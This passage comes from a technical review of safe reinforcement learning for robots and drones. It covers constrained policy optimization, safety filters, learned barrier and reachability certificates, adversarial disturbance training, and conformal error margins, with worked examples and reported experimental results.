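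The experiment on objectives is convincing, but the comparison in the table is less fair. The learned policy had trained on many simulated drones with different thrust and drag (domain randomisation), while the predictive controllers planned with a single nominal model. A robust predictive controller, with limits tightened for the same range of thrust and drag, would have been a fairer comparison. All three methods received near-perfect position measurements from cameras around the hall.

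### Later comparisons

If the objective explains the result, a predictive controller should race better with the same objective. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, tested this with a controller that simulates thousands of random action sequences at every time step and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. This kind of controller doesn't need a smooth objective. It flew well with the gate-progress objective, but on each of three simulated tracks one of two contouring controllers was faster. On a real drone it took 6.56 seconds, compared with 5.84 for the faster contouring controller.

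So the objective alone did not make a model-based controller the fastest. This may be because the controller looked only 0.6 seconds ahead, whereas reinforcement learning can account for rewards much further in the future. Zhao and colleagues did not fly a learned policy, and they reported times and accuracy but no crash rates. Their results therefore don't contradict Song and colleagues' main finding, which was about reliability.

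*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier comparisons had favoured learning in three ways. The learned controllers had often been optimised for the exact measure later used to score them, trained on the right kind of flight and given information about the path ahead, while their rivals lacked some or all of these advantages. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave the same advantages to a geometric controller, a fixed formula with eight adjustable gains, most of the gap disappeared on tasks that involved following a moving target. The geometric controller settled closer to the target, while the learned one recovered faster from a bad start and so was better for agile flight. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that learning has no advantage as an optimiser when the task is to follow a plan.

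The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that predictive control did better than reinforcement learning in most studies with a known model, by less than 4 per cent in two cases and 16 per cent in another. Reinforcement learning did better in some studies with poor models, but those studies did not include robust control.

Racing specialists still disagree about how reinforcement learning compares with other methods. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring control as more consistent than reinforcement learning in real flights at comparable lap times, but Song and colleagues measured the opposite. Contouring control needs careful hand-tuning at the track, which could explain some of the difference. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) notes that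 learned policies often need extensive retraining for a new track, while a planner can produce a solution almost immediately. But it offers its planner as a benchmark, not as a system to outfly learned policies in the real world. *Race to Recovery* (2026), which reviews both cars and drones, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach at the limits of vehicle performance.

Race results support that view. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and three human world champions. The hall had no motion-tracking system. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone's controller, a network with three layers of 64 neurons that commands the motors directly, 500 times a second. The drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds.

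The team trained several networks and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable network took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. Hardware or development problems caused most of its failures. Simulated lap times closely predicted the real ones, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the errors of the drone's vision system. This limits the use of simulated crash counts as evidence of safety.

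Crashes often decide these races. The tournament results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots the Delft drone beat, or for either drone in the final. At the next championship, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim and TII Racing's drone were tied at four wins each, according to DroneDJ. The drone then hit a gate and did not recover, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama, and Kim won.

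### A budget for failures

Song and colleagues' reward discourages collisions but does not forbid them. A drone that crashes loses 10 points, as much as it gains for 10 metres of progress, plus whatever reward it would have collected in the rest of the race. If a riskier line saves enough time, the policy will take it. This is reasonable in a race, but a designer who wants to limit failures must guess a penalty, train the policy and see how often it fails.

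The constrained Markov decision process replaces the penalty with a budget. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities for the next state. The constrained version, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds the first section's limit d on the average total of a cost c:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

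The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor, which earns 10 points, or a shortcut past an open stairwell, which earns 12. On the shortcut, it falls down the stairs once in 500 trips on average. Each fall has a cost of 1, the constraint limits expected cost to 0.001 per trip, and discounting is negligible. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability p has an expected cost of p/500, so the best permitted policy sets p to one half. It earns about 11 points per trip and falls once in 1,000 trips on average. If a hundred robots each made 20 trips a day under this policy, they would average two falls a day in total, even though each robot satisfied the constraint.

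The budget allows these falls, and the optimal policy uses all of it, because leaving any unused would mean giving up reward. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that forbidding failure altogether amounts to a budget of zero. Under that budget the robot should never take the shortcut. But a learning algorithm has to estimate the cost from experience, and there is a 45 per cent chance that the robot will make 400 trips past the stairwell without falling. The estimated cost would then be zero, and the shortcut would seem to be within the budget.

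Constrained Policy Optimization, which Joshua Achiam and three colleagues published in 2017, was designed to respect the budget throughout training. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from this record how a small change to the policy would alter the total reward and the total cost.
3. Among policies within a set distance δ of the current one, choose the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. If there is none, make the change that lowers the cost fastest.

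The distance limit matters because the record describes only the states that the current policy visits. The method comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

cost after the update ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the values Oh and colleagues used to run the algorithm, the last term is about 1,400ε. If each tick costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing once ε reaches 0.07. The formula also assumes that the algorithm solves step 3 exactly, with true averages instead of estimates.

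A simpler alternative is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ during training, raising it while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel noted that this is integral control, and that it overshoots and oscillates. They added terms for the current excess cost and its rate of change, as control engineers usually do to reduce these problems.

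### Safety Gym

In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. The agent controls a simple robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker, and has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. In their tests, each run lasted 1,000 time steps, and the budget allowed an average cost of 25 per run.

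Algorithms without a constraint earned the most reward but far exceeded the safety limit. The versions with an adjustable multiplier roughly met the limit but earned less reward. Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks, which the three researchers attributed to the approximations in its update. Achiam had led the work on that algorithm, so he had no incentive to report poor results for it.

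These results come from an early stage of the field, but they showed that a bound proved for an ideal update can provide little information about the update a computer actually performs. The benchmark now has a successor with more tasks, Safety Gymnasium (2023).

### Filters in the training loop

A filter that operates during training can prevent individual failures, instead of limiting how many occur on average. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding, a filter of this kind for problems that can be described with a finite number of states. The engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies a coarse model of how the environment can behave. A computer then treats safety as a game against the environment, much as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does, and lists the actions in each state that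 still allow the rule to hold forever.

One of their examples, given here with round numbers, is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed it falls by between 0 and 1. To protect the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 97 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and the level could reach 103. The shield therefore permits opening only up to 94 litres and closing only from 3 litres upwards. Within those limits, the learner can choose freely, for instance to save energy.

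A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check its chosen action and replace it if necessary. Both methods depend on the accuracy of the coarse model. If a burst pipe can drain 5 litres a second and the model doesn't account for this, the shield can let the tank run dry.

Machines that move continuously have no finite list of states. In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology put a control barrier function in the training loop instead, with a Gaussian process to learn the error of the dynamics model as data came in. Their main addition concerned what the learner does with the corrections. If the learner ignores them, it may propose the same unsafe action thousands of times. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to predict the corrections that the filter had made so far, and used

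action = learner's proposal + predicted correction + whatever correction is still needed

The learner therefore explored around actions that were already nearly safe. In simulations of a pendulum and a line of cars, the algorithms with a filter stayed safe throughout training and learned faster than the same algorithms without one.

### Does filtering harm learning?

Researchers had good reasons to expect the opposite. A safe set that is too small can exclude the best behaviour, control can switch rapidly between the filter and the learner, and on-policy algorithms get no useful data while the filter is in control.

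Filtering can also hide the differences between proposals. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 3 m/s, and the best speed for the next bend is 2 m/s. Proposals of 4, 6 and 10 m/s all become 3 m/s and earn the same reward. A learner that starts at around 10 m/s gets no signal to slow down, and improves only once it happens to propose a speed below 3 m/s.

Oh and colleagues agree that these things happen but say they need not limit the learner's final performance. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest safe set. One of them, Jaime Fernández Fisac, had already co-written a survey arguing that such a filter does not reduce the performance of the best task controller. The theorem extends this claim to learning in partly random environments.

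Call the filter φ, so that φ(s, a) is the action the machine carries out when the policy proposes a in state s. The learner treats the filter as part of its surroundings. The best total reward V(s) that it can get from state s then satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(next state)] }

where the next state follows from the filtered action. For a policy that must choose only safe actions, the best total reward satisfies

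V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)] }

The filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, and the two maxima are over the same options. For the robot at the bend, choosing any speed and capping it at 3 gives the same options as choosing a speed between 0 and 3. Because γ is below 1, an equation of this form has only one solution, so the two values of V are equal in every state of the safe set. A policy that comes close to the best filtered reward is therefore equally close to the best safe reward, as long as it keeps the same filter after training.

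The proof does not require the filter to make the smallest possible correction. A filter that braked hard after every unsafe proposal would lead to the same optimum, though perhaps much more slowly. Oh and colleagues leave general results on how fast learning converges to future work.

They also assume that the perfect filter exists, every training run starts inside the largest safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time. Cheng and colleagues' filter keeps updating its model during training, so it meets the last condition only once the updates have died down. An action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in the safe set, so the random part of the dynamics must in practice be bounded. For example, if a gust of wind could have any strength, even if strong gusts were rare, no action near an obstacle would count as safe.

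Under the theorem, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered problem, provided it still tries enough of the states and actions. Proofs of convergence exist mainly for simple cases, such as algorithms that use a table with one entry per state and action. For large neural networks, the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a target inside a walled square with four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 ticks on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

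They tried two filters, both using a fallback policy trained to keep the car safe. The value filter uses a network's estimate of whether a state is safe. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 ticks of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes safely to a stop. Both filters were used with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm that reuses old experience. They compared the results with Constrained Policy Optimization and with unfiltered soft actor-critic, whose runs ended at the first violation.

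| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | none | about the same as without a filter | highest |
| Value filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | nearly identical to the rollout filter | clearly below the rollout filter |
| Soft actor-critic, no filter | most on Circle, second most on Goal | about the same as with a filter | clearly below the rollout filter |
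| Constrained Policy Optimization | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower; caught up when run to convergence | hardly any; when run to convergence, similar to the value filter |

Filtering evidently did not harm learning here, and it helped on Circle, where the rollout-filtered learner converged much faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast laps tend to end with the learner hitting the wall, so a learner without a filter wastes much of its experience on crashes. There was less to gain from filtering on Goal, where the direct route is often clear.

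The fair comparison for judging the filter is between soft actor-critic with and without one. The comparison with Constrained Policy Optimization is less informative about filtering. That algorithm discards its data after each update, so it needs more ticks than soft actor-critic, whether or not the latter uses a filter. Its networks also had 64 neurons per layer against 256 for the others, although Oh and colleagues describe the models' capacity as identical.

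### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that enforcing safety with a perfect filter does not reduce performance. A perfect filter requires exact knowledge of which states are safe, so the result does not cover filters built from a wrong model.

If the filter on the braking car underestimates the car's brakes, it sets the speed limit too low, and training will find the best policy within that limit but cannot get past it. If the filter overestimates the brakes, it lets the car approach too fast to stop. A human driver might never have approached that fast, but a learner rewarded for speed will keep trying faster approaches until the filter stops it, so training tends to find the places where a filter is too permissive.

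The value filter in the experiments had errors of this sort because a network estimated its safe set. Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations, but the filter still allowed some violations.

The rollout filter let none through, but it had two advantages that it would lack on most real machines. It predicted the car's motion with the same simulator the car was driving in, so its model was exact. It also had a known safe state to aim for, because a stationary car in a walled square stays safe. On a real robot, the simulator's errors would affect each simulated rescue, and the designer would have to leave a margin for them.

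The filters also needed training. Their fallback policy learned by trial and error for 2 million ticks, 20 times as long as the learner had on Goal. The violation count excludes that period, when the simulated car almost certainly crashed many times. A designer can reuse one filter for any number of tasks without retraining it, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. If the crashes would destroy the hardware, though, the filter has to come from a simulator or an already trusted model.

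## Safety certificates learned from data, from 2019

Barrier functions are hard to find by hand, and reachability grids become impractical at five or six state variables. A model of a walking robot needs 30 to 50 of them, according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore began training neural networks to approximate the missing function. In 2019 Jaime Fernández Fisac and four colleagues adapted reinforcement learning to compute reachability values, and other groups soon trained barrier functions on recorded data.

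Engineers call such a function a certificate because confirming that its properties hold at every state proves that the system is safe. Training produces only a candidate, which has to be checked separately, and checking is usually harder than training.

### Turning the barrier condition into a training loss

A barrier function h must be positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and at each safe state some action must keep it from falling too fast. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, turned these requirements into a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

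loss = Σ [m₁ − h]₊ over safe states + Σ [h + m₂]₊ over unsafe states + Σ [m₃ − (dh/dt + γh)]₊ over demonstrations

The bracket [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A state therefore adds nothing to the loss once it meets its requirement with a margin m to spare. (The full version also weights the three sums and penalises large network weights.)

The first two sums need only states labelled safe or unsafe, but such labels don't ensure that some action can keep the machine inside the learned set. Robey and colleagues criticise an earlier method for relying on labels alone. The third sum addresses this by using known equations of motion and the action an expert took to calculate how fast h was changing.

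Relying on the expert's action can cause training to distort a valid barrier function. At 60 m from the obstacle and 20 m/s, the barrier filter for the braking car required braking at 3 m/s² if the brakes could deliver 4 m/s². If the driver in the recording braked at only 2 m/s², then dh/dt + γh is −5 and the loss penalises h, even though h is valid and the driver could have braked harder. Training would then change h to fit the driver's habits. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, also from 2020, calls this shortcut computationally expedient but possibly conservative.

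Robey and colleagues want experts to demonstrate moving away from danger as well as staying clear of it. In their basic method, the unsafe samples come from a thin layer around the states the expert visited, so unfamiliar states count as unsafe. They used 400 runs of an automatic controller for two simulated aircraft that had to avoid each other, a system with six state variables in all. They also tried recordings of people steering both aircraft in a browser game.

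### Learning reachability values

A network can also approximate the value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the smallest distance to failure that the controller can guarantee. One method, DeepReach, picks states at random and penalises the network for failing to satisfy the reachability equation there. It needs no labels. The approximation has the form

V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t) · N(x, t)

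where N is the network and l(x) is the present distance to failure. At the final time T the second term vanishes, so V is exactly right there whatever the network's weights are. Training then works backwards in time from that point.

Few random samples land near the edge of the safe set, where a filter has to be accurate. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) therefore compute trajectories that only just stay within the limits and add states along them to the training data. They start where a trajectory just touches the limit and integrate backwards using Pontryagin's principle, a condition that optimal trajectories satisfy. They tested the method on a human-driven car at the limit of its grip, using a model with eight state variables. Training converged faster, and the filter failed less often and took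 about 3 milliseconds per decision.

Reinforcement learning can do without the equations. It trains a critic, a network Q(x, u, d) that estimates the smallest margin along the rest of the run if the controller now takes action u, the disturbance takes the value d, and both then play as well as they can. After each simulated tick, training moves Q towards the target

(1 − ρ) · l(x′) + ρ · min{ l(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

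Here x′ is the next state, u′ and d′ are the next action and disturbance, and ρ is a discount slightly below 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas this target keeps the minimum. A run with margins of 5, 3, −1 and 4 metres has a high total of 11, but its minimum of −1 shows that it crashed.

### Training against an adversary

A designer can draw the disturbance in this target at random, but a random draw is rarely the worst case. If the worst case requires each of five separate quantities to be in the most harmful tenth of its range, random draws produce it about once in 100,000 attempts.

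*ISAACS* (2022) trains an opponent instead. One network controls the machine and is trained to raise Q, while another chooses the disturbance and is trained to lower it. The critic learns from their matches in a simulator. Each network can end up good only at beating the latest version of the other. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), ISAACS counters this by updating the disturbance and critic more often than the controller and by keeping a leaderboard of past opponents. Training finds bad disturbances within a bound set by the designer, but it does not check whether that bound is right.

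Nguyen and colleagues built a safety filter from such a pair. It works like the rollout filter on the Safety Gymnasium car, except that the learned adversary pushes the simulated robot throughout each rollout. The filter accepts an action only if the robot never falls during the rollout and ends it in a stable stance. Simulating a rollout can take several ticks, and when it does, the filter decides only every few ticks.

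They tested it on two four-legged robots with 36 state variables each. In training, the adversary could push the torso with up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if anything but a foot touched the ground. In the experiments, people pulled on the robots as the robots walked. The table gives results for the first robot, a Ghost Robotics S40. The critic filter looks up the critic's value for the proposed action instead of simulating a match.

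| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, under tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Single tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Runs without a fall, rough ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to goal, rough ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

Ten runs are too few to show a reliable difference between seven successes and four, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can pull a robot exactly the same way twice. The third row is more persuasive. With the gameplay filter, the robot never fell in a run whose tugs stayed within the training bound of 50 newtons. It also never fell on rough ground, which the training had not included, though it took two and a half times as long as the unfiltered robot did in the runs where the unfiltered robot stayed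 up.

On the second robot, a Unitree Go2, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs. The same walking policy fell in all 10 runs without it, but the manufacturer's walking controller prevented a fall in 7 of 10. The filtered robot withstood a stronger tug, 215 newtons against 135. Even so, much of the gap between 0 and 8 is due to the weakness of the unfiltered policy.

Another test supports using an adversary. The policy trained against one resisted pulls of 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while a policy trained on random disturbances resisted only 43 to 72. A controller that simply held a fixed pose resisted at least 140 newtons, but it can't move the robot from place to place. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the policy's objective matters. A policy trained with an adversary only to avoid falling overreacted on the real robot and flipped over almost immediately.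 The policies that did well had learned to reach a stable stance.

Later work has used the same Go2 robot. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training to make it converge more reliably. Its robot stayed upright through a 25-second test with tugs peaking above 120 newtons, though one test does not give a failure rate. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) had the robot jump a gap. In simulation, a filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but it then fell on landing. The new filter also requires safety after landing, and with it the real robot crossed, landed and stayed upright. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) had the robot play an attack-and-defence game against a person. A policy trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, the algorithm with a safety budget, broke the safety rule in every attack, and two other comparison policies stayed safe in only 30 to 60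 per cent of theirs. The policy trained with a safety filter stayed safe more often.

Learned certificates for the largest systems have been tested only in simulation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and Thorup, 2026) reports accurate value functions for problems with up to 80 state variables, and its filter also worked on a small physical car. Grid methods cannot solve problems with 80 variables, so accuracy at that size can only be checked on problems whose solution is known in some other way.

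### Intervening before the last moment

Errors in a learned value do most harm to a filter that waits until the value reaches zero. If the network overestimates the margin, the fallback takes over too late. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, published in April, use the same kind of critic as a barrier. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

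min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β(V) can be 0.9V, for instance, so that one tick may use up at most a tenth of the margin. They prove that the exact V is a valid barrier function for the largest robust safe set. The filter never needs the equations of motion, because Q already accounts for the effect of the action. A further network supplies the worst disturbance for each action, which saves the computer a search at every tick.

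In simulation, the new filter kept a Go2 robot safe in all 50 trials with pushes of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 38 per cent of trials with a filter that switched at the last moment, and in 16 per cent with no filter. The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot barely moved forward.

After fifty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test also favours the new filter, because the adversary that pushed the robot was the same network that the filter uses to predict pushes. A different adversary might expose other weaknesses. Oh and colleagues say that the theorem covers the exact solution and does not directly apply to a network that approximates it.

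### Checking every state

For every certificate in this section, a loss near zero means only that the network meets the condition at the sampled states. If the network fails the condition in a region that makes up one part in 100,000 of the state space, 100,000 random samples have a better than one in three chance of missing that region. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) states that a learned certificate does not inherently give a sound safe set and needs formal verification.

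Testing poses a similar difficulty. *ConDR* (2026), a method for making learned reachability more cautious, tests its filters on simulated systems with 3 to 13 state variables. Two of these, with three and six variables, can be started from states known to be safe. Without a filter, the aircraft in those runs collided only 14 to 22 per cent of the time, so in most runs there was no collision for a filter to prevent. For the larger systems, nobody knows which starting states are safe, so a collision may have been unavoidable from the start.

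Formal verification checks whole regions of states at once. A program takes a box of states and computes a lower bound on the barrier condition that holds everywhere inside. If the bound is positive, the condition is satisfied throughout the box. If it isn't, the program splits the box and computes a bound for each piece, a procedure called branch and bound. Splitting helps because bounds are loose on large boxes. For example, suppose the condition's value is x − 0.9x for x between 1 and 2. The true value is never below 0.1, but bounding the two terms separately gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. On the piece from 1 to 1.1, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which verifies that piece. When the program finds a state that actually violates the condition, it can add that state to the training data. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) includes this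 loop in training.

As with grid methods, the number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Dividing each of the Go2's 36 dimensions into ten intervals would give 10³⁶ boxes. Branch and bound splits boxes only where necessary, but larger networks need finer splitting because their bounds are looser. The verification program also needs the robot's equations in a form it can bound, which a physics simulator with many foot contacts does not readily provide.

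**Sampling with a smoothness bound** checks points instead of boxes. In one example, Robey and colleagues required h to be at most −0.3 at each unsafe sample and placed the samples so that every unsafe state was within 0.033 of one. If h changes by less than 9 per unit of distance, it changes by less than 0.3 over that distance, so it is negative everywhere in the unsafe layer. They carried out the whole check, including the condition on dh/dt, for a system with two state variables. The number of samples again grows exponentially with the dimension. For a neural network, computing the smoothness bound exactly is also intractable in general, and the easy estimate, which multiplies the norms of the layers, is very loose. For example, three layers of norm 5 give a bound of 125, which requires samples about 14 times as close together as a bound of 9 does.

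**Local correction** keeps the learned function V and repairs it where it is wrong. It applies the exact reachability sweep only at grid points where the sweep would lower V, then at the neighbours those changes affect, until nothing changes. The states where V is still at least zero then form an invariant set, up to the error of the grid. Local correction is among the repairs for approximate certificates that So and colleagues list. It saves most of the computation if the learned function is nearly right, but it still needs a grid around the places it repairs.

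**Run-time rollouts**, such as the gameplay filter's matches, leave the certificate unproved and check a single future from the present state. This is the only one of the four repairs that researchers have used on a walking robot's full 36 variables. In simulation, the gameplay filter caused no failures at any match length as long as each match had to end in a stable stance. When a match only had to avoid a fall, short matches led to more failures than having no filter. The filter relies on the idea that a strategy that beats the worst opponent beats all of them, but training does not guarantee that the learned opponent is the worst. The filter also needs an accurate simulator.

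### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a network's measured errors to set an error margin that holds with a stated probability, even when nobody can prove the network correct. It makes no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

Suppose engineers run a learned filter 99 times on cases it was not trained on and record how much it overestimated safety each time. If they want a margin that the next error has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, they take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

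With 99 calibration errors, the next error is the hundredth. If the hundred errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is as likely as any other, the new one is equally likely to have any rank by size. It therefore has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. For N calibration errors and a target miss rate α, the margin is the error ranked (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. A 5 per cent target requires at least 19 errors for a finite margin, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error.

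If the 95th error is 0.4, the filter accepts an action only when the predicted safety is at least 0.4 above the threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) mentions earlier work that used conformal prediction to verify learned reachable sets before the machine runs.

The 95 per cent is an average over all possible draws of the calibration cases and the new case, but an engineer has only one calibration set. About one in 40 calibration sets of 99 cases gives a margin that covers less than 90 per cent of new cases, and the engineer cannot tell from the errors whether theirs is one of them. The figure is also an average over situations. If a tenth of the cases are bends and the rest are straights, a margin that holds on every straight but in only half of the bends still has 95 per cent coverage.

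The larger difficulty is that conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data, and successive states of a moving car are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before. Calibrating on whole runs, with one error taken from each, avoids this problem if future runs resemble the recorded ones. But the filter changes which states the car visits, and new weather or a worn tyre may do the same. A calibration set gathered on dry roads does not give 95 per cent coverage on ice. Conformal prediction therefore replaces the assumption in Gaussian-process bounds about how smoothly the error varies with one about how the future resembles the past.

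### A margin that widens after a miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in 2021. Adaptive conformal inference keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which sets the margin, and updates it after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target, missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if not, and λ sets how fast αₜ changes. With α and λ both at 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025, so one miss cancels 19 hits. If αₜ was 0.05 before a miss, it falls to 0.0025. With about a hundred errors on record, no finite margin is wide enough for that level, so the margin is infinite for the next three ticks and the fallback takes over. After that, the margin equals the largest error seen so far.

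The long-run miss rate comes out right for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. Over T ticks it differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above this is 20/T, or 2 percentage points after 1,000 ticks.

A correct miss rate doesn't guarantee safety at any single moment. A rule that ignored the data and set an infinite margin on 19 of every 20 ticks, and no margin on the twentieth, could also miss exactly 5 per cent of the time. The adaptive rule widens the margin only after an error, which is too late if the car has already hit the wall. It also narrows the margin when there are no misses, so a car that has driven a long straight without one reaches the next bend with less protection than it had at the start of the straight.

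Huriot and colleagues, also in April 2026, put this rule inside a learned reachability filter. At each step, the network predicts the safety of the proposed action. One step later, the computer compares that prediction with a value based on the resulting state and counts any overestimate as the error. The fallback takes over when the prediction minus the margin is too low. They tested the filter on simulated cars that see their surroundings through images. The first car's speed and steering varied at random by up to 100 per cent, which its training had not covered. With both varying, the car spent 2.4 steps below the safety threshold per run of about 600 steps, compared with 3.4 under a fixed-threshold filter. With only the steering varying, the adaptive filter cut the number from 4.8 to 1.7.

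The second test was a harder version of the Goal task in Safety Gymnasium, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 40% target | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The third row is the best evidence for the method. The adaptive filter used the fallback less than the fixed threshold did, reached slightly more goals, and still had fewer than a third as many unsafe steps. It evidently intervened at better moments. Both filters, however, reduced the number of goals the car reached by about four fifths.

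"Unsafe" in this table means that the learned value was negative, not that a collision occurred. The guarantee has the same limit, since it bounds only how often the learned value drops below its predicted floor. The same network supplies both the prediction and the value used to check it, so if it represents a pillar as empty space, the two can match until the collision. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and they assume only that the fallback is the safest policy available from the network, not that it is safe.

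### Learning a model first or the filter directly

An ordinary barrier function rates states, so a filter needs a model to predict which state an action leads to. When no model is available, engineers can learn one from data and then build the barrier on it. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, call this the indirect route and object that its errors compound, because the model may predict the wrong next state and the barrier may then rate that state wrongly. If the prediction error can shift the margin by 0.3 and the rating error by 0.2, the filter has to keep a margin of 0.5 to cover both.

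Their alternative is a function Q(x, u) that rates an action in a state directly. With the signs arranged so that positive means safe, it has to meet three conditions:

- every state in its safe set satisfies the constraints;
- from each of these states, some action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0;
- every action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to another state in the set.

The filter picks the best action among those with Q ≥ 0, without predicting the next state. Training needs only records of a state, an action and the state that followed. The equation that Q must satisfy can have several solutions, so He and colleagues add a small loss term that favours the one with the largest safe set.

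They describe three ways to train Q, with stronger guarantees when the designer supplies more prior knowledge. Reinforcement learning needs no prior knowledge, but its error could be any size, so it has no formal guarantee. The other two ways use either a controller already known to be safe or an existing barrier function. For these, they can prove that the filter satisfies the constraints, provided the learning error stays below a known bound and the designer tightens the constraints to match. In simulations of vehicle control, their framework satisfied the constraints and performed its task better than both model-based methods and reinforcement learning with penalties.

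The indirect route has two sources of error, as the compounding argument shows, but their sum is not necessarily larger than the direct route's single error. Q has to cover every combination of state and action, so it may well be less accurate than a barrier over states alone trained on the same data. If Q can be wrong by 0.6, an indirect route with errors of 0.3 and 0.2 would be the better choice. A learned model can also be reused when an obstacle is added or a limit changes, whereas Q has to be retrained.

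Errors in a model are also easier to measure than errors in Q. A model predicts the next state, which can be checked against sensor readings one time step later. Q predicts whether the machine can stay safe forever, which no sensor can measure, so Huriot and colleagues had to check their network against its own later output. Learning Q directly doesn't always avoid a model, either. The Go2's Q was learned from matches in a physics simulator, which is a detailed model of the robot, so any error in the simulator is now part of Q, where a designer can no longer see it separately.

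## Constraints learned from images and language, from 2024

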